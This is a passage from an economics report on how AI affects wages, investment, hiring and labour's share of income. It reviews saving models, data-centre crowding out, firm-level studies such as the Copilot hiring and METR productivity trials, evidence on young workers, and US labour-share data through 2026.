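| Second generation | 26.3 | 98.2 | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Long run | 23.0 | 91.9 | 45.9 | 23.0 |

The first generation produces more than before, but every later generation produces less. Everyone has a job, and the machines remain cheaper than workers at the fifth task, so no firm has a reason to switch back. The benchmark argument fails here because it treats the capital stock as fixed. People who have already retired when the machines arrive gain the most, because their capital earns 52.5 instead of 40. The initial gain would have to be about 9.5 percent, instead of 5, to keep output from eventually falling below 100.

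Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues applied a similar idea to software in *Robots Are Us* (2015). Programmers earn high wages while they write new code. But code lasts, so firms need fewer programmers as it accumulates, and a boom can give way to lower wages and less saving.

This result depends on who saves. If people in the example saved 30 percent of all income, including income from capital, the first generation would save 31.5 instead of 26.3. The second would produce 107.6, and output would eventually reach about 110. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that people save a much larger share of their capital income than of their wages, so a shift of income towards capital pays for more investment.

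The United States is probably closer to Wossnig's assumption than to the table. As Hall noted in the discussion of capital taxes, wealthy people supply most American capital, and a typical worker's saving matters much less. Foreign investors can also make up for lower saving at home, though they then receive the return. The mechanism seems more relevant to a country where most saving comes from wages and foreign capital is scarce. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that even there, a government could leave every generation better off by passing some of the gains to the young.

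### Investment that AI displaces

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament that machinery would not hurt workers. By 1821 he had changed his mind, as Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills*. Ricardo worried that capital invested in machines would no longer be available to employ people.

The economist Paul Krugman sees a similar problem in the construction of data centres. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Companies increasingly borrow to fund this spending. The Bank for International Settlements reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that the largest technology firms issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025.

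When unemployment is low, heavy borrowing for AI investment drives up interest rates and discourages other investment. Krugman (2026) shows in *AI Versus Everything Else* that US business investment in computing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while other investment has fallen. High interest rates matter less to buyers of AI chips than to builders of houses and factories, because the chips lose their value within a few years anyway. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, largely because foreign investors financed the boom. Krugman finds no sign of a similar inflow of foreign money now.

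The timing fits his explanation but does not prove it. Manufacturers also faced tariffs in these years, as West points out, and some other investment might have fallen even without AI.

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) estimates how many fewer jobs capital supports in data centres than elsewhere in the economy. A large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The rest of the economy has about $700,000 of capital per worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs there. If technology companies spend $10 trillion on data centres by 2032, that capital will support roughly ten million fewer jobs than it would have elsewhere.

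In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), Krugman predicts slower wage growth rather than ten million more unemployed, and says that real wages could conceivably fall. As a rough calculation, about 160 million American workers use $700,000 of capital each, or $112 trillion in total. If every dollar spent on data centres displaces a dollar of other investment, other workers end up with about 9 percent less capital. With capital's share of income at 40 percent and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of one, their wages would be about 4 percent lower than otherwise, or about 7 percent lower with an elasticity of 0.5. This calculation leaves out anything that AI adds to their productivity and assumes complete displacement, which is unlikely.

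Wages can fall without output falling. When investors choose data centres over factories because the return is higher, net output rises, as in the benchmark. It falls only if the data centres turn out to be worth less than what they displaced. Krugman thinks this is a real possibility, because the tax code subsidises data centres, even more so since the most recent tax law, and because companies make expensive mistakes. Meta, for example, spent $80 billion on its virtual-reality "metaverse".

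Such a mistake would be slow to show up in GDP. A $1 billion factory that loses 5 percent of its value a year has to earn $115 million a year to give investors a net return of 6.5 percent. A $1 billion data centre that loses 20 percent a year has to earn $265 million for the same return. If the data centre earned only $200 million, it would still add more to GDP than the factory, but it would add nothing to net output because the full $200 million would be needed to replace worn-out equipment.

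Krugman's argument also depends on the state of the economy. In a slump, spending on data centres would put unemployed people to work and probably encourage other investment. AI spending is therefore unlikely to displace other investment during a slump caused by weak demand, although such a slump could follow a period of displacement if the boom in AI investment ended suddenly.

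## What studies of firms and workers have found

In these models, AI's effect on wages and output depends on how much it saves on each task and on whether firms then want more or fewer workers. Researchers have measured the savings mostly by comparing people who work with and without AI. They have studied the demand for workers by tracking hiring and employment at firms that adopted AI.

### Gains on individual tasks

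Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced agents worked slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. In the 2023 working paper, the gain was 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices and low-skilled agents.

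Resolving 15 percent more issues per hour means spending 13 percent less time on each, a saving of 0.14 log points. The novices' gain corresponds to 0.29 log points. Korinek and colleagues' estimate for mid-2026, 0.30 to 0.45 log points, is at least twice the average gain in this study. The agents used an assistant from 2023 or earlier, so improvements in AI since then may explain some of the difference.

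Early results for experienced workers were worse. In the first half of 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to the programmer Simon Willison, they took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's own reports of how AI affected their work.

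METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but considers the results unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they probably had the most to gain from it. *AI coding tools and productivity* reports that AI sped up the 10 developers who returned from the first trial by 18 percent and 47 new participants by 4 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a gain of 6 percent across the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

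### Hiring after firms adopted a coding assistant

A trial measures how a tool affects existing workers, but not whether employers will hire more people. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied hiring at 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 percent of American programmers. The firms all used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, and from January 2023 they could also buy its AI coding assistant, Copilot.

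Firms that bought Copilot had been hiring faster than other firms in 2021, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of contract reviews that GitHub and its customers had scheduled before Copilot went on sale. At a large firm, the legal, security and purchasing departments all have to approve new software, and a contract review already brings them together. Firms with an early review therefore tended to adopt Copilot early, for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

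A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole decline came from the 19 percent of firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Dividing the overall fall of 0.079 log points by 0.193 gives a fall of 0.41 log points at those firms, or 34 percent fewer hires. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 percent, the paper's headline result. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so the 7.6 percent figure is more reliable.

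Two checks support the link to Copilot. Reviews that took place before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring. Later reviews did not reduce the hiring of accountants, which would have fallen under a general hiring freeze.

Raymond and Dillon found no increase in departures and no detectable change in the total number of technical workers, but a year of reduced hiring would change that total too little for the study to detect. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6 percent fewer for a year would leave it with 16 fewer technical workers, or 2 percent of the total. If hiring stayed that low, the gap would reach about 3.5 percent after two years.

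Most of the decline was in junior jobs. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, with no detectable fall for experienced ones. The experienced engineers that firms hired had, on average, finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier than previous recruits, and more of them had a graduate degree.

So firms hired fewer of the kind of workers who gained most from AI in the customer-support study. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior programmers mostly write separate pieces of code that a firm can easily specify and check, while experienced engineers combine coding with design and judgement. This resembles Autor and Thompson's account of expertise, in which a job's value depends on the tasks that remain after automation.

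Copilot was not the only reason for weak hiring. Technical hiring at these firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before they could buy Copilot, and was 29 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022. Copilot explains 10 to 19 percent of that fall under the more cautious assumptions, and 51 percent if every adopter cut hiring as much as the firms that adopted because of a review.

The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Later systems that carry out long programming tasks by themselves could reduce hiring further or affect experienced engineers too. Dillon works for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Raymond, who is at MIT, has a Microsoft Research fellowship.

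### Firms that grew after adopting AI

Other studies find that firms grow after they adopt AI, even when they need less of some kinds of work. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023, so their results mostly concern AI from before ChatGPT. They used the CVs of each firm's AI specialists to work out what the firm used AI for, then identified which of its other employees' tasks were similar. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by 2 percent relative to other skills.

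The effect on a whole occupation depended on how many of its tasks AI could do. A rise of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced the occupation's share of the firm's employment by 14.5 percent over five years. But for a given average, concentrating exposure in fewer tasks by one standard deviation raised the share by 7.5 percent. A system that files expense reports, for example, leaves employees more time for their other tasks, while a customer-service chatbot affects most of what a support agent does.

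Hampole and colleagues used data on where each firm usually recruits graduates to separate the effect of AI from the effect of being the kind of firm that adopts it. Some universities began to produce many more AI graduates, which made adoption cheaper for the firms that usually hired there. Those firms then grew faster in revenue, profits and employment. Within firms, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3 percent relative to the least exposed ones, but the growth of the adopting firms slightly more than offset this. Food preparation and serving lost employment share, even though AI could do few of its tasks, because employers in that business rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

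Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, also find employment growth, in this case among firms using generative AI. They linked payments through Ramp, a business expenses company, to employment records for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared it with firms that adopted later. Over the next two years, the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had 10 percent more staff and 12 percent more entry-level staff. The other adopters showed no significant change.

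AI probably did not cause all of this growth. The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees and had typically grown by about 9 percent in the year before they adopted AI. In 3 of the 11 earlier months checked, their headcount already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms. They spent about $34 a month per employee on AI, or roughly $900 a month for a firm of average size, while ten percent more staff would cost such a firm around $28,000 a month in salaries. AI could be useful enough for that small outlay to lead to so much hiring, but it seems at least as likely that firms bought more AI because they were about to expand. Two of the authors work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment data.

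Firms can also replace people who are not on their payroll. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payments through an expense platform to study firms that hired freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Those that had relied on freelancers most before ChatGPT adopted AI earlier and cut their spending on freelancers. For each dollar they cut, they spent only about 3 cents more on AI. This would be a saving of 97 percent, far more than in any of the trials, only if AI did all the work that the dollar used to buy. Firms may instead have dropped some of the work or given it to employees who now use AI, whose time is not counted in the 3 cents. Stevens is one of the two Ramp employees who conducted the study of growing firms.

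### Why the results can all be true

Bessen's condition from earlier in this report helps explain why adopting firms can grow even if AI reduces employment overall. A firm that cuts its price attracts customers from its competitors, so demand for one firm's product is much more elastic than demand for the whole industry's. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 1,000 units. One adopts AI and needs 20 percent fewer workers per unit, so it lowers its price and wins many of its rival's customers.

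| | Units before | Units after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopts AI | 1,000 | 1,500 | 100 | 120 |
| Its competitor | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 60 |
| Industry | 2,000 | 2,100 | 200 | 180 |

Suppose one of two firms in an industry adopts AI, and it then employs 20 percent more people while the industry employs 10 percent fewer. A researcher who compared the two firms would wrongly conclude that AI creates jobs. Such comparisons can also overstate job losses, because people whom one firm does not hire may find work at another.

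The firms also differ. In the Copilot study, the average firm was 47 years old and had over 8,000 employees. Ramp's heavy AI users were mostly small technology, finance and professional firms, which have more room to grow when their costs fall.

Even the choice of whether to measure hiring or headcount can change the sign of the result. When Raymond and Dillon simply compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, the buyers' hiring fell by 10.1 percent relative to the others after ChatGPT's release, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7 percent. Both figures mostly reflect the buyers' hiring boom in 2021. Hiring then slowed, but most of the people hired during the boom stayed.

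### What executives report

Most executives have not yet noticed any effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of their paper, 69 percent of firms used AI, but more than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported none on labour productivity. The average gain in productivity was 0.29 percent.

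Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, with about two-thirds of the reduction coming from less hiring. American executives expected employment to fall by 1.2 percent, while American employees expected AI to increase it by 0.5 percent.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, most of them American, over the same winter. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, with cuts at large firms and slight growth at small ones. When asked directly, they said AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied productivity gains of only about 0.8 percent in finance and other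 highly skilled services, and about 0.4 percent elsewhere.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue will catch up later, as in the J-curve. Executives may instead be overestimating what AI has done, as METR's programmers did.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find a larger effect in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, which uses the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, mostly at medium and large firms, without reducing employment. Successful European firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This method assumes that whatever led the American firms to adopt AI did not raise their European counterparts' productivity in other ways.

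Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain in output per worker to more capital per worker and conclude that AI has helped workers instead of replacing them. That conclusion does not follow, because so-so automation also raises output per worker mainly through extra capital, yet it replaces workers. Stable employment at a growing firm does not rule out replacement either, since the firm may have moved people to other tasks.

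Baslandze and colleagues, by contrast, find that added capital explains only a small part of the gains. One reason is that many firms, especially small ones, rent AI through subscriptions, which they record as running costs rather than investment. The models count rented AI as capital, so company accounts can understate how much capital, as the models define it, firms use.

### Young workers

The most debated evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew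 by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 percent. As in the Copilot study, firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

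AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percentage points. It is unclear which figure is closer to AI's effect. The control may remove the effect of something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, the control also removes part of AI's own effect.

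The decline is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by 13.2 points in the payroll records but by 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that survived the whole period.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) documents a decline in exposed jobs that predates ChatGPT's release, and technical hiring at the firms in the Copilot study also began to fall in early 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Their relative position in these occupations fell by about 30 points from its peak in mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom, which was over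 by late 2022. The other 17 came later and took the occupations well below their position in 2018 and 2019. Interest rates don't seem to explain this, because adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to them leaves the result almost unchanged.

Similar declines in young workers' employment happened long before generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government data on private employers to compare exposed and other industries. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell about 16 percent relative to that of workers aged 35 to 44. The relative decline in the same industries was about 15 percent during and after the 2001 recession, and 18 percent during and after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both earlier periods,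 but not in the recent one, so an ordinary downturn doesn't fit the recent data well.

Studies that identify which employers use AI could help settle the question, but they disagree. Meng and Chen report that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, while Baird and colleagues found that firms with Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Baird and colleagues compared firms that chose to adopt Copilot with other firms, a type of comparison that Raymond and Dillon warn about.

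Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers and workplaces to data on AI use. They also found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was no larger at workplaces that encourage employees to use AI. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, at least in Denmark. The evidence is weaker if employers cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, or if people use AI at work without encouragement.

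### What finding no effect can rule out

Studies of the whole American workforce mostly find no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), Meng and Chen ask how large an effect these studies could have missed.

Employed Americans spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Meng and Chen compare the employment data with an extreme case in which firms turn every saved hour into fewer jobs. In this case, if people in one occupation use AI for 10 percentage points more of their working time than people in another, they save about 3.6 percent more of their hours, and employment in their occupation falls by 3.6 percent relative to the other. The data cannot rule out a fall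 of that size, because one standard comparison excludes only falls of more than 3.9 percent. In a second comparison, the extreme case is a fall of 3.5 percent, and the data exclude only falls of more than 4.5 percent.

So these studies cannot distinguish an economy in which AI has displaced nobody from one in which firms have turned all the saved time into job cuts. The calculation assumes that the time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure, which nobody has verified. Still, AI has saved so little time to date that even job cuts matching all of it would be hard to see in national data.

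The same figures can be used to check whether AI could explain the gap among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so a 19 percent shortfall among those workers amounts to at most about 1 percent of all jobs. Reported time savings could account for that only if firms turned roughly half to three-quarters of all the time saved into fewer young hires. That is possible, but firms would have to place almost the entire adjustment on one small group.

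### Automating and augmenting use

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task over to the model ("automative" use) or work on it with the model ("augmentative" use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment changes with both kinds of use and with total use. The table shows the change in an occupation's employment from November 2022 to June 2026 associated with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, holding the other measures fixed.

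| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The estimates for automating use are statistically significant only for workers aged 30 or younger, and those for augmenting use only for workers aged 41 or older, with weaker evidence for the oldest group. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Meng and Chen find a difference in the same direction in a national survey, but their estimate is imprecise.

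The result is a little surprising, since both kinds of use should affect jobs equally if the hours saved and the price are the same. One explanation is that people save more time when they hand over a whole task. Another is that they hand over mostly standardised work, which firms used to give to beginners.

The categories also correspond only loosely to automation and augmentation in the models. A conversation shows what the user asked for, but not what happened to the answer. If an analyst asks Claude for a complete report and then spends an hour checking it, the conversation looks like automation, although a person still does part of the task. Refining a draft with Claude looks like augmentation, even if it replaces work a junior colleague would once have done. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now write "complementary" instead of "augmentative", partly because growth theory already uses "augmenting"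 for technology that multiplies the effective amount of labour.

Some measures of exposure combine automating and augmenting use in a single number. Meng and Chen's calculations about null results use a measure that counts augmenting use half as much as automating use. No model in this report implies that weight. Augmenting use should count as zero when measuring displacement and fully when measuring the cost saving.

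Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to describe in their own words which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. Executives mentioned replacement most often, relative to enhancement, for office and administrative support. They more often described professional, technical and sales work as enhanced. They expected routine clerical jobs' share of employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years.

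### Looking for new tasks

The models also require an estimate of how many new tasks appear for people as AI takes over old ones. The closest evidence comes from *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026). The researchers used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, and to judge which of them generative AI could greatly speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advertised job contained fewer such tasks than before. Firms advertising fewer jobs of the exposed kinds accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs accounted for 39.5 percent. The rest came from the two changes happening together.

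So employers are rewriting jobs as well as choosing different ones to fill. This could be reinstatement, meaning the creation of new tasks for workers, but a rewritten advertisement may not contain any. For example, an advertisement for an accountant might drop data entry and put more weight on meeting clients, which accountants already do. The wording may also change while the accountant's work stays the same. The shift also began while technology firms were cutting back for reasons other than AI.

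Another hint comes from Baslandze and colleagues, who found that the firms with the largest gains in revenue per worker were more likely to have invested in AI to develop better products or reach customers than to cut costs. New products often need new kinds of work, but the survey did not measure whether people or machines do that work. None of these studies estimates the reinstatement ratio, so the values in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are still based on assumptions and the history of earlier technologies.

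## What has happened to the labour share so far

Economists use the national accounts to measure how firms divide the income from work, because employment records show only who has a job. The accounts put American workers' share of income at its lowest since records began. Most of the decline came before generative AI, so the question is how much AI could have added to it.

### The American record

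For about fifty years after 1947, labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector stayed at around 63 percent, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The share fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s and again during the financial crisis of 2008, then stayed roughly level for a decade. It has been falling again since the pandemic.

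| Period | Labour's share of nonfarm business output |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2017 (average) | 56.5% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The figure for 2000 comes from Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*, and the latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The other rows are calculated from the latest figure and the index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

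Many news reports give a different record low. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent, then the lowest in the series. It later revised its figures back to 2021 to match the annual update of the national accounts, which raised the second quarter to about 53.4 percent. The third quarter's 53.0 percent is therefore a new record low, even though it is higher than the 52.8 percent first reported. The 0.6-point revision is large compared with the 0.9-point fall over the past year, and another revision is due on 8 December, so a single quarter deserves little weight.

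The long decline does not depend on such details. Labour's share has fallen by 10.9 points since early 2000, and 7.4 points of that fall had occurred by 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Before 2000 the labour share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008 it fell more steeply and did not recover. In June 2026 the New York Fed economists thought the years since the pandemic looked more like the older pattern, with a jump, a modest fall and then a flat stretch, and that a longer expansion might bring the share back up. But the flat stretch did not last, and the share has fallen by a full point since the first quarter.

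JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), instead sees a shift in level between the years before and after the pandemic. Such a shift would be hard to blame on generative AI, which arrived later and spread gradually.

### Why another measure is below 50 percent

US employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which they made up less than half.

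This measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees, while the bureau's measure includes the self-employed but covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. If the whole economy produces $100, nonfarm businesses produce $76, and labour receives 53 percent of that, or about $40. Employees across the whole economy receive $49.60. Adding the other $24 of output and removing the self-employed therefore raises measured labour income by only about $9.

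Labour's share is lower for the whole economy than for businesses alone. The whole-economy figure includes homeowners' notional rent in total income and doesn't count self-employed people's earnings as labour income. Together these lower the figure by more than the high labour share of government and nonprofit organisations raises it. Both measures are valid, but "less than half" refers to employees' share of all income, not labour's share of what businesses produce.

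### Pay, prices and productivity in 2026

Output per hour in nonfarm business rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour's share fell by 1.6 percent of its previous level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Labour's share rises with hourly pay and falls when output prices or productivity rise, so one can also calculate from the published figures how fast output prices rose.

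| Percentage change | Hourly pay and benefits | Output prices (implied) | Output per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | +4.0 | +7.0 | +2.1 | −4.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | +2.9 | +2.0 | +3.6 | −2.7 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | +4.5 | +4.1 | +2.1 | −1.6 |

The two recent falls look different. In the second quarter, prices rose much faster than pay, and labour's share would have fallen at an annual rate of almost 3 percent even if productivity had not grown. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, describes that spring and summer as a time of oil-driven inflation. When prices jump and pay adjusts slowly, income shifts to owners for a while, even without automation. In the third quarter, pay rose faster than prices, but the gap was smaller than productivity growth. That is closer to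 what we would expect from automation, though we would also expect it if firms kept more of the gain from any other improvement.

Workers' hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 1.0 percent over the year because consumer prices rose less than the prices of what businesses produce. With the same productivity growth, pay would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points more if labour's share had stayed the same.

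### Other countries

Garga and Olivei of the Boston Fed describe a noticeable decline in the labour share across both developed and developing economies. In Autor and Kausik's data for Japan and ten European countries, however, the average share was nearly flat between 1995 and 2021. It rose by 0.06 percent a year, which would raise a share of 60 percent to 60.9 percent after 26 years.

Both descriptions can be right. Labour shares in several European countries fell during the 1980s, before Autor and Kausik's data begin, and an average can hide falls in some countries and rises in others. Still, the contrast makes it harder to attribute the American decline to technology alone, because German and Japanese manufacturers also bought robots and software, and European offices use much the same programs as American ones. Either something particular to the United States mattered, or other countries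 had wage-setting rules, industries or competition policies that offset the effects of the same technology. The comparison ends in 2021, so it does not measure the effects of generative AI.

### Too many explanations

Grossman and Oberfield list the main proposed causes of the long decline in the labour share: new technology, globalisation and the rise of China, the market power of large firms, weaker unions, and changes in the workforce as population growth slows and education rises. They complain that the research explains the decline "many times over", because the effects that separate papers attribute to each cause add up to far more than the decline itself.

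One reason is that the causes overlap. A manufacturer might install software to manage foreign suppliers, close a unionised plant, undercut its competitors and end up dominating its market. Its labour share would fall only once, but separate studies of technology, trade, unions and market power could each attribute the whole fall to the cause they examine.

Grossman and Oberfield emphasise the pitfalls of comparing industries or regions at one time, since a difference between them does not show how the national share changed. Suppose labour's share falls by 3 points in industries that compete with Chinese imports and by 1 point in the rest. A researcher comparing the two groups would attribute 2 points of the fall in the exposed industries to imports. But if workers who lost their jobs there also pushed down pay elsewhere, imports caused part of the 1-point fall too. If something else raised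 the share everywhere, the national effect could be smaller than the comparison suggests.

Timing gives a little evidence about the causes. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, in the middle of the labour share's steepest fall, so globalisation is a plausible explanation for that period. It is a weaker explanation for 2025 and 2026, when the United States was raising tariffs.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* states the bargaining-power view most strongly. It blames slow wage growth on deliberate policies that reduced typical workers' power relative to employers, and regards technology, including AI, as largely a distraction. However, union membership had been shrinking for decades before labour's share fell, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason for the delay.

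The recent data fit the bargaining-power explanation better in one respect. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share*, econjared points out that workers used to win a larger share when unemployment was low, but this time their share fell. The post quotes the journalist Greg Ip, who reports that since the end of 2019 hourly wages have risen by 3 percent and profits by 50 percent, both after inflation. Perhaps low unemployment no longer gives workers the leverage it once did. Employers who can automate a job or move it abroad would also have more leverage, so the effects of bargaining power and technology are hard to separate.

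Part of the older decline comes from how the labour share is measured. By one estimate, the treatment of the self-employed alone accounts for about a third of it. Measurement does not explain the fall since the pandemic, because Garga and Olivei find that fall under several measures and definitions.

### Technology or market power?

The cause of the decline in labour's share matters because a fall of the same size is worse for wages when it comes from higher profit margins than when it comes from automation.

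The New York Fed economists checked whether output had moved towards industries that pay a smaller share of their income to workers. They divided the economy into 14 sectors and split the change in the payroll share (wages without benefits) into changes within sectors and shifts between them. The whole decline between 2019 and 2024 came from changes within sectors, as it did in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012.

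This rules out, say, a national shift from health care to manufacturing as the cause, but not the growth of dominant firms. Suppose two retailers each have half of the market, and one pays 40 percent of its income to workers while the other pays 70 percent. Labour's share in retail is 55 percent. If the first retailer grows to 80 percent of the market, labour's share falls to 46 percent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays to workers. The New York Fed's calculation would count this as a fall within retail.

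Garga and Olivei (November 2026) study narrowly defined industries, such as food manufacturing and air transport, from 2019 to 2025. They find that the labour share fell in many of them. They conclude that technological change plays some role in explaining the differences between industries, while the evidence for a standalone rise in market power is more limited.

The two causes should affect productivity differently. If a factory automates its packing, labour's share falls and output per hour rises. If the factory instead raises its prices after its main competitor closes, labour's share also falls, but the factory is no more productive than before. Industries have experienced each cause to different degrees, so economists can compare them.

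Technology can itself create market power, and Garga and Olivei say this may still be happening. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2026) model the connection in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*. In their model, mark-ups can rise because productivity becomes more unequal between firms, overhead costs grow relative to the cost of each unit, or there are fewer potential competitors. These causes cannot be distinguished using mark-ups alone, because a leading firm can raise its mark-up either when its rivals disappear or when its own costs fall. The economists therefore add data on business dynamism, meaning how firms start, grow and close.

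*Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power* (Horwich, 2026) reports that technology since 1980 made the economy more productive, but fewer and fewer firms captured the gains. Mark-ups rose sharply at the leading firms, and the cost of the technology kept new competitors out. For example, a large retailer can spread the cost of a $50 million logistics system over thousands of shops, while a newcomer with ten shops cannot.

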